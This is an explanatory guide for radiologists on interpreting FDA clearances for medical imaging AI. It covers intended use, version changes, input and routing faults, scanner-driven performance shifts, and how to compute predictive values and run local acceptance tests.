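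In 2022, the FDA reminded health care providers what stroke imaging software is for in a letter titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. *U.S. FDA Warns Not to Diagnose Using Stroke Triage Software* reports that real-world evidence had suggested some providers might not know the intended use, which could lead to misdiagnosis and then injury or death. A digest of the letter by the research firm Hayes includes advice that users understand which vessels the manufacturer designed and tested the device for. The FDA added a new study of the devices' performance to the letter in 2023 but left its recommendations unchanged.

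In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. That seems likely, because stroke must be treated quickly and an alert on a phone can look like a diagnosis.

### Ambiguous descriptions of the user

Annalise Enterprise has an unusually clear statement of who should use it. In February 2026, the American College of Radiology complained that other products' intended-use statements have sometimes contained "ambiguous user descriptions", which fail to separate the clinicians who interpret the images from staff who have only secondary or operational contact with the device. The College was commenting on a petition to exempt such software from premarket review. It thinks that selling one system to a whole hospital explains some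 of the vagueness, and warns that it can lead to medical use that changes the device's risks.

The Brainomix summary describes the tool's users in three different ways. Its indications refer to "hospital networks and trained clinicians", another passage gives the primary users as "medical imaging professionals", and the comparison table lists only "Clinician". Medical imaging professionals include technologists, and trained clinicians include emergency physicians, who may have no training in reading brain CT. The tool can send its alerts and compressed preview images to a phone, but the summary makes notified clinicians responsible for reviewing the full images, which implies that they can read them.

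Imaging Technology News (2026) described qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray CADe tool cleared in February, as support for emergency physicians and family doctors as well as radiologists. According to the indications reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, users must not take its output as the primary interpretation. A family doctor who cannot read a chest X-ray confidently has no interpretation of their own to use instead.

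The College represents radiologists, who stand to benefit from narrower wording, but anyone who reads the summaries can see the ambiguity. A hospital can deal with it by writing its own list of permitted users for each model instead of relying on the manufacturer's phrase.

### Using a model outside its clearance

Off-label use means using a product for a purpose, patient or image that the regulator has not cleared. Clinicians may generally do this lawfully. The FDA controls what manufacturers sell and promote, and BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*, published when the agency issued its stroke letter, says clinicians remain "at liberty" to depart from the label. The American College of Radiology recommends that a practice's legal or compliance staff advise on the scope of each clearance and on off-label uses.

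Some departures from the cleared use matter much more than others. A 21-year-old's brain scan probably differs little from a 22-year-old's, so running Annalise Enterprise on it is technically off-label but unlikely to mislead anyone. Using the tool to rule out further imaging for a patient with weakness down one side is also off-label, and the patient could miss the chance of treatment as a result. In both cases the published accuracy figures no longer strictly apply, and the user has to judge how much the new situation differs from the tested one.

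Off-label use can also happen by accident. Brainomix's software is unsuitable for scans that show tumours, aneurysm coils, shunts or movement artefacts, and its label excludes patients who had neurosurgery in the past six weeks or a stroke diagnosis in the past four. An automatic routing rule may not have access to any of this information before it sends the scan. The radiologist who opens the images and sees a coil is often the first person able to recognise that the output should be disregarded.

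### When the model changes

A 510(k) summary describes a product as of one date. The software may later change under the same name on the hospital's screen.

The label for the previous version of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, for example, said that the tool was not intended to detect isolated subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding over the brain's surface that typically causes a sudden, severe headache. For the 2025 version, the company replaced the bleeding algorithm with one that used a new network design and new training data, and dropped the limitation. The new version's sensitivity for this type of bleed was 85.7%, but the confidence interval ran from 61% to 98%, so the test must have included few such cases. A radiologist who reads the new summary while the hospital still runs the old version will expect the tool to detect a type of haemorrhage that the old label excluded.

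The American College of Radiology recommends that practices record the version of every model they deploy, and that manufacturers supply release notes and warn customers before installing a new version.

Brainomix obtained a new clearance for its changes, but some manufacturers don't have to. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, describing future changes, how it will develop, validate and release them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling duties and when a change still needs a new submission.

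Only a minority of devices have such plans so far. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that the FDA authorised 86 AI devices between April and June 2026, and that 12 of their records mention a plan. Twelve of the clearances were "special" 510(k)s, a shorter route for manufacturers modifying their own products, and the modifications included new outputs and new patient populations. *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (Hall, 2026) reports that the qXR-Detect clearance also includes a plan.

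For a model with a plan, the public summary can go out of date without any new entry in the FDA's database, so the current IFU is the document to trust. For one device type, software that uses machine learning to take measurements, a June 2026 regulation in the eCFR requires the labelling to state that a plan exists, describe the changes made so far and the current performance, include a version history, and explain how users will hear about modifications. The regulations for the four detection, diagnosis and triage types contain no matching requirement, so users of those devices may have to ask about changes.

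### One underlying model, several permitted uses

In September 2026, DeepHealth received clearance for Chest XRay, a CADe tool built on a foundation model. A foundation model is trained on a very large collection of data, in this case chest X-rays, so that developers can adapt it to many tasks. The cleared product, however, detects and locates only four categories of finding, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026): nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the central chest and lung roots, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung.

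The underlying model may well have learned patterns that correspond to a broken rib, but the clearance does not cover rib fractures, so the radiologist can't infer anything from an unmarked rib. qXR-Detect, also a CADe tool for chest X-rays, does cover bone. A radiologist who moves between two hospitals with different tools could see similar boxes on similar images and need to draw different conclusions from an unmarked area.

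The type of clearance also limits how the product may be used. A DeepHealth executive described Chest XRay as supporting "the urgency of high-impact acute care", which a hospital might take to mean triage. But the CADe regulation excludes triage, so a hospital that wants a tool to reorder its worklist should look for a separate clearance under 892.2080. The technology behind a product does not widen what the user may do with its output, though it may affect how the product fails. The College has cautioned that foundation models may carry different risks from older, single-task networks.

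The same underlying model is already used in Europe, in a CE-marked product that analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements. For most imaging AI, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can apply the mark. The European counterpart of intended use is the "intended purpose", which the manufacturer states in the label, the IFU, its promotional material and its clinical evaluation.

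The intended purpose gives much of the same information about patients, images and users. The evidence is harder to find, because EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices. A European radiologist will usually have to get test results from the instructions for use or the manufacturer. Neither authorisation applies in the other market, so a function available in Europe under the CE mark is not available to American users unless the FDA has also cleared it.

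### Models without clearance

Some models in clinical use have no clearance to check. A hospital's own data scientists may have built one, or a clinician may want to try a general-purpose model that accepts images along with text. The American College of Radiology recommends extra oversight for models outside FDA regulation. This might include an ethics review by the institution's review board, more resources for monitoring after deployment, and additional legal and privacy checks.

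The one advantage of a locally built model is that its developers can test it on the hospital's own patients and scanners. The test still has to use patients whose data was not used in training, preferably from a later period, or the results will overstate the model's performance. Nobody outside the hospital will have examined that test, and the model will have no instructions for use unless the developers write them.

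General-purpose models are harder to check. They will usually give a fluent answer to a question about a chest X-ray, but the provider may not have published a patient population, a list of findings or a sensitivity for the task. DeepHealth's clearance applies to its finished product, so it does not support a radiologist's use of another foundation model on the same X-ray.

In both cases the governance group can use the headings of a 510(k) summary as a template to record the finding, scan type, patients, users, test results and exclusions before anyone relies on the model. Completing this record might take a few weeks of testing for a hospital's own haemorrhage detector. There may be no test results to record for a general-purpose model, in which case the radiologist has no basis for giving its answer any weight against their own reading.

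## Checking what went into the model

A clearance describes the images a model is supposed to receive. The images it receives for a particular patient depend on how the technologist ran the scan and on routing software the radiologist doesn't see. When the wrong images go in, the model often still returns a result, which may look like any other.

### What the model receives

A CT examination consists of several series, or stacks of images built from one or more passes of the scanner. It may contain quick positioning views, slices in different planes, and images from before and after a contrast injection. In *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, Wen, Quinsten and colleagues (2026) had 963 series to sort from 200 examinations at University Hospital Essen, or nearly five per examination. Many models use only one series.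 Others, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow*, also need clinical information or several series that show change over time.

Routing rules choose the series by reading the image file's header. In DICOM, the standard format for medical images, the header has labelled fields, or tags, for details such as the scanner and the type of examination. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a rule that sends a CT scan to a liver model only if the description reads "ABDOMEN FOR LIVER DONOR WITH CONTRAST" and the scan came from one of a few pilot scanners. If a technologist picks another description for the same examination, the model doesn't run unless a clinician sends the images by hand, and a clinician in a hurry can pick the wrong series.

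The radiologist usually looks at more images than the model analyses, and sometimes at different ones. In the lung-screening study *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025), the radiologists searched for nodules on 10 mm slabs and measured them on 1 mm slices that showed edges more sharply, while the software worked from one version of the scan at a time.

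Earlier examinations can matter just as much. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model that analyses the four standard views from a woman's current mammogram. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier images to compare, the model recalled 7.1% and the first human reader 11.8%. Among women who had attended before, the model had the highest recall rate, probably because the human readers could see when a suspicious patch had not changed in three years.

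### When there is no finding to see

What a reader can conclude from an unmarked scan depends on what happened to it on the way through the software.

| What happened | What the reader may see | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished and found nothing | "No finding", or no mark | The model detected nothing within its scope on those images |
| The model is still processing | Nothing yet | Nothing, and a result may arrive after the report |
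| The model rejected the images | A reason, or nothing | Nothing about the patient, though the technologist may be able to fix the fault |
| The scan never reached the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| The model analysed only some of the images | An ordinary-looking result | Something about those images only |

Even the first row needs careful interpretation when the software is a triage tool. The American College of Radiology advises users to treat an unflagged exam as standard risk, not lower risk, even when the hospital has tuned the tool for maximum sensitivity.

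Software can record a negative finding separately from a failure to process the scan. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that writes specifications for connecting medical software, describes how in its *Radiology Technical Framework Supplement* (2022). A model that checks for a collapsed lung and finds none can store "absent" as a result. IHE left the details of failed processing to the systems that manage workflow, so a viewer that displays only results may still show a failure as a blank.

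Unprocessed examinations are not especially rare. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed a model across 112 medical facilities in Moscow in 2021 and 2022. The model did not process 8,348 (1.4%) of the 601,609 examinations the facilities sent it. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day would see about two unprocessed ones every three days.

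The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to disclose, among other details, the images used, the processing status and the reason for any rejection, which all help a reader check the input. The model's confidence is less useful for this, because a model can return a high score for an unsuitable image. There is also no settled way to report confidence. IHE's committee recorded "Don't know" as its answer when it asked how algorithms should encode confidence in each result.

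### The wrong series or a missing view

Routing by header fails when the header is incomplete. In the Essen examinations, Wen and colleagues found that 42.9% of series had no header information about contrast. In a public set of colon CT scans, the figure was 92.9%.

Suppose a model estimates liver fat from how dark the liver looks on a scan without contrast. Contrast brightens the liver, so if the model receives the contrast series by mistake, it may report a normal value for a fatty liver. Because that value will look plausible, the radiologist can catch the error only if the output identifies the series or the radiologist thinks to ask which one was used.

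Some hospitals therefore check the images themselves before the model runs. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a liver-fat system that checks the billing code, analyses the images to confirm that no contrast was used, and looks for an axial series with a suitable, uniform slice thickness. In their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies also prefer checking image content to relying on headers. The sorting software can make mistakes too, although the Essen software chose correctly in 217 of 222 selections across three test tasks.

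A model may also receive the right examination but analyse only part of it. In Moscow, most of the technical defects were mammograms for which the model had analysed only one, two or three of the four standard images. Vasilev and colleagues traced the defects to the configuration of mammography machines, settings technicians had entered wrongly, faults in the image archive and errors by the developer. The average defect rate fell from 9.0% to 1.0% as the developer corrected the software. A reader can spot an incomplete analysis by counting the images in the output, but not from the overall score alone.

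Sometimes the correct series stops reaching the model. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a case at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms it built. One of them maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI scans and averages 29 runs a week. Its weekly count fell to zero after someone renamed the series on the scanner, because the routing rule still used the old name.

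A radiologist who is missing one result may reasonably assume that it is late. The Mayo team noticed the problem from a weekly email of run counts, and the MRI technologists then confirmed that the name had changed. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to flag missing results themselves, which delayed their reports.

### Unsupported protocols and reconstructions

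A CT scanner's computer builds images from raw measurements using a filter called a reconstruction kernel. A soft kernel smooths out noise, while a sharp one brings out edges but leaves more noise. Radiologists often want both versions of the same scan, so it is easy to send a model the wrong one.

Mao and colleagues measured how much this matters by running a commercial nodule model on different reconstructions of 300 chest scans from a Chinese lung-screening trial. They focused on the nodule with the largest solid part, which determines the patient's follow-up. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the scans contained a solid or partly solid nodule big enough to count. The model identified 86 of those scans as having one (a sensitivity of 77.5%) with a medium-soft kernel, compared with 35 (31.5%) with a sharp kernel.

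The patients, the scanner and the model were the same, so the kernel is the obvious explanation. The model still detected most of the important nodules on the sharp images (82.0%, compared with 87.4% on the medium-soft ones), but it often misclassified them. When the model's largest nodule was the one the radiologists had chosen, it agreed with them on the type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp one. For example, it labelled one solid nodule as calcified, which usually suggests a harmless nodule.

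The fault would therefore often appear as a mark in the right place with the wrong label. A radiologist who compares the label with the image can catch it, but one who reads only the summary may find no nodule listed as needing follow-up.

Using 1 mm or 2 mm slices made no significant difference in this study, but that may not hold for other products or much thicker slices. *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, a review of 100 studies, lists slice thickness, kernel, radiation dose and variation in measured density among the main sources of unreliable performance. It also reports that, in several studies, sensitivity for nodules of 6 mm or less fell by 15–18% on low-dose scans.

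Images can also be too detailed for a model. The Mayo Clinic introduced photon-counting CT scanners, a newer type that can produce larger images and thinner slices. A model that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail on many of these scans, and it processed some for more than an hour before stopping with no result. The specialists who normally correct the model's outlines had to draw them from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

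Those specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each seemed unique. Cook and colleagues found the pattern only when they compared a year's failures and successes. The clinic then stopped routing images larger than 512 by 512 pixels, or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, to that model. This saved time, but some of the clinic's most detailed scans now get no output, and a user who does not know the rule could mistake the missing output for a delay.

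### Motion, metal and devices

Artefacts are the input fault that a radiologist is best placed to notice. Movement blurs an image, and metal can cause streaks on a CT scan or distort an MRI. A model may mark a streak as a lesion or miss a lesion hidden beneath it, but the radiologist can see the streak in either case.

*Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer* recorded technical issues in six cases, or 7%. The study was small, and the confidence interval for this rate ran from 2% to 12%. In one case, the radiologist discarded a software finding because of an artefact. In another, the radiologist judged that the different MRI images did not line up but could still outline the two findings.

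The technologist can act earlier than the radiologist, because the patient may still be on the table. Repeating a blurred series then takes a few minutes, but if left until the next day it may require another appointment. Some software also grades image quality. The developer of the Moscow mammography model added a component to do this after the model did poorly in its first accuracy test.

Medical devices in the picture can cause a less obvious error. Samala, Drukker and colleagues (2024), in *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*, warn of shortcut learning, in which a model bases its answer on a feature that merely accompanies the disease. Their example is a model that responds to breathing tubes instead of the severity of COVID-19. Its scores could look right for most patients, because the sickest are the most likely to have a tube. A radiologist might become suspicious on seeing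 a high score for a patient with a tube and fairly clear lungs, but would need several such cases to be confident of the cause.

### New scanners and software upgrades

A change in the scanner's software can alter a model's results without making the images look worse to a person. The best-documented case comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial model, Mia, on 55,916 mammograms that the service took between April 2016 and March 2019 on five machines of the same make and model.

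Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold its manufacturer had set beforehand, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. The manufacturer had not evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine before, so it used some of the local mammograms to calculate a new threshold.

The new threshold worked for a while, but then the recall rate jumped on four machines, on a different date for each. Mia's monthly rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the jump and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, but the image headers showed that the rise coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

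The upgrade did not worsen the human readers' performance. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before it and 87.9% after, so a radiologist looking at the new images would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The manufacturer eventually supplied two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. A score of 0.35 would therefore mean "recall" for an image from the old software and "do not recall" for one from the new, so a reader cannot rely on the score alone to check the input.

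With both thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women in the test set and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected. The first reader had recalled 5.4% and found 261. The study covered one product at one centre, and its data are old, but later work on other models supports its findings.

Kelly and colleagues saw a similar effect with Google's model. Its recall rate was 10.9% on the same model of machine as in Scotland and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. When they ran the model silently at 12 London screening sites from late 2023, it initially recalled 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had set the threshold on data from about eight years earlier. They attributed the mismatch to newer machines, changes in how people read, and a different mix of patients, so equipment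 was probably only part of the cause.

A mismatch can also make a model too quiet. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three models on Swedish mammograms from two manufacturers, setting each threshold on one manufacturer's images and applying it to the other's:

| Threshold set on | Applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
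|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Philips | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Philips | GE | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |

If a mismatch made the model flag far too many healthy women, radiologists would soon complain. They might welcome a mismatch that reduced false alarms, even though the model would also miss more cancers. A single mammogram would not reveal either problem.

### Patients unlike the test population

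A radiologist can easily see some of the ways a patient falls outside the group on which a manufacturer tested a model. For instance, Google's mammography model excludes women with breast implants, as well as examinations with missing or extra views. Kelly and colleagues point out that a screening service using the model in place of a second reader would still need a person to read those cases.

The disease can be unusual as well as the patient. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* found that two commercial lung-nodule models did worse when a patient had several nodules, or very large or atypical cystic ones. In the Chinese study, the software did not mark a growth of 39,810 cubic millimetres, roughly 4 cm across, because it treats anything above 30,000 cubic millimetres as a mass and leaves it out of the nodule results. A radiologist would be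 unlikely to miss a growth of that size, but an unmarked scan could mislead anyone who used the output to decide which scans to read first.

Weaker performance in a whole group of patients is much harder to notice. In 2024, Derek Nguyen of Duke University and colleagues ran a breast model on nearly 5,000 mammograms from women without cancer, so the study could measure false alarms but not missed cancers. Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* reports that all three characteristics affected the results. Nguyen told Healthcare in Europe that few demographically diverse databases exist for training and that the FDA does not require diverse data for validation.

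The newer British results are more reassuring. Kelly and colleagues compared the Google model with the first reader in 115,973 women and found no consistent disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. For two groups, including women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers, they could not rule out that the model's sensitivity was more than five percentage points below the first reader's. They estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which is far more than one radiologist could judge from experience.

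The right threshold can also depend on the age of the women screened. All three models in the Swedish study performed better in women over 70 than in women in their forties. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold using only the younger women and applied it to everyone, false positives rose by 130% to 232%. A threshold that suited Sweden's programme for women aged 40 to 74 may therefore not suit a British service, which screens women from 50 to 70.

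### An input check for the reading room

A radiologist who knows the model can check most of what is visible in a few seconds, with the examination already open:

1. **Status:** has the model finished with this examination? If the screen does not say so, treat a blank as "not run".
2. **Images:** did the model use the right series, with or without contrast as required, and all the views it needs?
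3. **Quality:** is there motion, metal or a device in the area the model had to analyse?
4. **Patient:** does age, an implant, recent surgery or anything else obvious put this patient outside the tested group?

If any answer is wrong, the radiologist should set the output aside and read the scan as if the model had not run. If the software does not show which images it used, the radiologist cannot answer the second question quickly, and the practice should press the manufacturer for that information. Radiologists should report repeated faults to someone who can fix them. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline et al., 2025), a syllabus from four professional societies, recommends that every user have a point of contact for sudden drops in performance.

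If renaming a series stops it from reaching the model across the hospital, the check cannot reveal the problem, so technologists need to tell the imaging IT staff before they rename one. The American College of Radiology recommends keeping each model's routing rules on file, which lets IT staff look up whether a particular scan should have gone to the model.

It also cannot reveal a scanner upgrade that shifts the model's scores. Medical physicists often manage scanner quality, so they are well placed to report an upgrade in advance and have someone compare the model's flag rate before and after. In Scotland, the four machines changed on different dates, so a radiologist reading from all five would probably have noticed only a gradual rise in recalls, with nothing on the screen to connect it to the upgrade.

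## Working out what the accuracy figures mean for local patients

A radiologist who opens a flagged scan wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity and on how common the disease is among the patients the hospital scans. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough on their own, because each describes a group of patients whose diagnosis is already known. A model's flags can be mostly right in one department but mostly wrong in another where the disease is rarer.

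### Calculating predictive values

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who don't have it. Both follow from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

- PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))
- NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

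The formulas are easier to follow as counts. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and three hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Correct flags | Missed cases | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 270 | 30 | 70 | 79% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

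The model is equally accurate in all three hospitals. At 1% prevalence, however, only ten of every 1,000 patients are sick, and the model can raise false alarms about the other 990.

A clinician can do this calculation mentally using the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity). With both sensitivity and specificity at 90%, the ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 9. At 10% prevalence the odds are 1 to 9, and a flag makes them even. The ratio also shows that specificity matters more than sensitivity when a disease is rare. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% doubles the ratio to 18, while raising sensitivity by the same amount increases it only to 9.5. At 1% prevalence, the higher specificity raises the PPV from 8% to 15%, while the higher sensitivity raises it to 9%.

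A high NPV is less impressive than it looks when few patients have the disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a sample of 346 emergency chest X-rays in which four patients had a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four, and its NPV was 99.7%. Software that never flagged anything would have had an NPV of 98.8%.

### The operating threshold and the area under the curve

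A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on its operating threshold, the score above which it flags a scan. The FDA summary for the stroke tool Annalise Enterprise gives enough detail to estimate how the choice of threshold affects patients. If 10% of 1,000 patients have a qualifying infarct and the scans have thin slices, the lowest threshold produces about 89 correct flags and 143 false alarms. The highest produces about 85 correct flags and 62 false alarms. The PPV rises from 38% to 58%, but the tool misses about five more infarcts.

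Developers often summarise a model's performance across all thresholds with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

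The sample curve in the University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* (2026), a teaching handout, has an AUC of 0.93. Suppose a model's scores for sick and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width with that AUC. At a threshold with 80% specificity, the model detects 89% of patients with the disease, and at one with 99% specificity it detects 41%. If 1% of all patients have the disease, 4% of the patients it flags have it at the first threshold and 29% at the second. A radiologist who knows only the AUC can't tell which of these thresholds describes the software they use.

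The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A scanner upgrade that raised every patient's score by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged, even if it tripled the number of flags.

*Making AI Severity Scores More Reliable in Radiology* proposes showing two error rates beside each score threshold: the share of flags that are wrong and the share of unflagged cases that have the disease. These rates, 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV, give the radiologist the probability that a result is wrong. But they change with prevalence, so figures calculated from the manufacturer's test set would be misleading in most hospitals.

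### How a test set flatters a model

Manufacturers usually test on a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a hospital would see, because a test on ordinary scans would need thousands of them to include enough positives. Innolitics' *Hyper Insight* summarises the clearance of a haemorrhage tool tested on 198 scans with bleeding and 196 without. Its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 98.5%, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that were right, was about 98% in the test. In an emergency department where 4.5% of head scans show bleeding, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 75%.

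That 75% is quite uncertain because the test included only 196 negative scans. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 95.6% to 99.7%, which corresponds to a PPV between about 50% and 93%. Because of that difference of about four points in specificity, a radiologist could find that half the flags are false alarms, or fewer than one in ten.

The choice of test cases can change a model's sensitivity and specificity, although a higher proportion of cases with disease doesn't by itself. If a model finds 98% of large haemorrhages and 70% of small ones, its sensitivity is 92% in a test set where 80% of the haemorrhages are large, but 84% in a hospital where only half are. The negative cases can also be too easy, if the developer picks clean scans from young patients and leaves out those with old surgery or calcification.

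*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that commercial haemorrhage tools were about eight percentage points less sensitive in clinical use than in validation studies. The drop was 13 points for epidural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer lining.

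### Cleared haemorrhage tools in ordinary hospitals

A Danish hospital's results allow an unusually direct comparison with the submitted figures. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) examined 844 consecutive emergency head scans that the hospital had run through RAPID ICH version 1.0 in 2021. Two senior neuroradiologists, who did not know the software's results, found bleeding in 63 of the scans (7.5%).

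The FDA clearance gave a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. Sensitivity held up reasonably well at 87.3%, but specificity was 74%, and the PPV was 21.3%. Prevalence accounts for only part of the disappointment:

| Figures used | Prevalence | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance figures, in a test set like those of two earlier studies of the software | 52% | 94% |
| Clearance figures, at the Danish hospital's prevalence | 7.5% | 56% |
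| The hospital's own measurements | 7.5% | 21% |

Anyone could have calculated the fall from 94% to 56% before buying the software. The further fall to 21% came from how the model handled these particular patients, and only a local test could have revealed it. The software raised 203 false alarms, compared with about 45 expected from the clearance figures. Thickened membranes around the brain, harmless calcifications, tumours and the after-effects of surgery explained about three quarters of the false alarms. The patients' median age was 67, and calcifications become more common with age.

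The Danish result came from one hospital with one scanner, and the manufacturer has since replaced the version tested. Antulov and colleagues cite a study of version 3.0 that found 96.2% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity at a prevalence of 10.7%, which gives a PPV of about 96%. A practice that rejected the product because of the Danish result would be judging it by a version that is no longer sold.

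*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three FDA-cleared haemorrhage tools in Stockholm on the same 3,902 emergency scans, using their makers' thresholds. Bleeding was present in 176 patients (4.5%).

| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Haemorrhages missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (maker anonymous) | 61.4% | 97.2% | 68 | 105 | 51% |
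| B (maker anonymous) | 63.6% | 97.5% | 64 | 94 | 54% |
| C (Aidoc) | 90.3% | 99.0% | 17 | 39 | 80% |

Two of the tools missed more than a third of the haemorrhages, so their sensitivity was well below the 80% that the Annalise summary describes as typical for a triage device. Because their makers asked to remain anonymous, readers cannot compare these results with the figures each company submitted. The true sensitivities may be slightly lower, since nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools classified as negative.

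### Lung clots, suspected and incidental

For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, what a tool's accuracy figures mean for a patient depends heavily on why the patient had the scan. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, a meta-analysis, reports that in studies of dedicated scans for suspected clots, FDA-cleared tools mostly reach sensitivities above 90% and specificities above 95%. It also found very large differences between studies, so its average is a poor predictor of a tool's accuracy at any one hospital.

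Some tools look for clots on scans ordered for other reasons, where clots are much rarer. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a review for radiologists, describes a test on more than 3,000 cancer patients having routine scans. The model's sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity 97.7%, but only 1.3% of the patients had a clot. Of its 104 alerts, 36 were right, a PPV of 35%. Other studies in the review reported PPVs from 10% to 83%.

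Sensitivity can also be much lower in daily use, partly because some scans never get analysed. At a hospital described in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, the tool skipped 21.3% of the eligible scans. It found 65.6% of the clots on the scans it analysed, but 60.0% of the clots on all eligible scans, which is the figure that matters to patients. The tool still seems to have helped, since the share of scans with a reported incidental clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63% after the hospital introduced it.

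### What the error calculator can predict

To use the American College of Radiology's error calculator, a practice needs the prevalence of the finding among the scans its routing rule sends to the model. It can estimate this by counting positive reports among those scans. It helps to count emergency patients and outpatients separately, because the positive predictive value could be 60% in one group and 15% in the other, and a single average wouldn't show the difference.

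Calculations from prevalence cannot correct a sensitivity or specificity that doesn't hold locally. With the clearance figures, the standard formula would have predicted that 56% of flags at the Danish hospital would be right. Such a forecast is still useful before purchase because it may show that a model would raise too many false alarms even if it performed as advertised. Later, the practice can compare the results of its own test with the forecast.

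### Local acceptance testing

The American College of Radiology recommends that local experts carry out acceptance testing, using criteria that suit the practice's patients and types of examination. They can test the software in a "sandbox", a copy cut off from the systems used for patient care, or give the live model to a few users first.

In comments to the FDA in December 2025, the American College of Radiology said that some institutions test a model over three to six months. They first run it in a sandbox on cases with known diagnoses, then have a limited group of users try it on everyday patients. They release it to everyone only if the accuracy and the users' experience are both good.

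Usually there are too few positive cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a model finds 45 of 50 haemorrhages, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The true sensitivity could plausibly be mediocre or excellent. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows for a disease with 5% prevalence.

| Ordinary scans needed | Positive cases | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity |
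|---|---|---|---|
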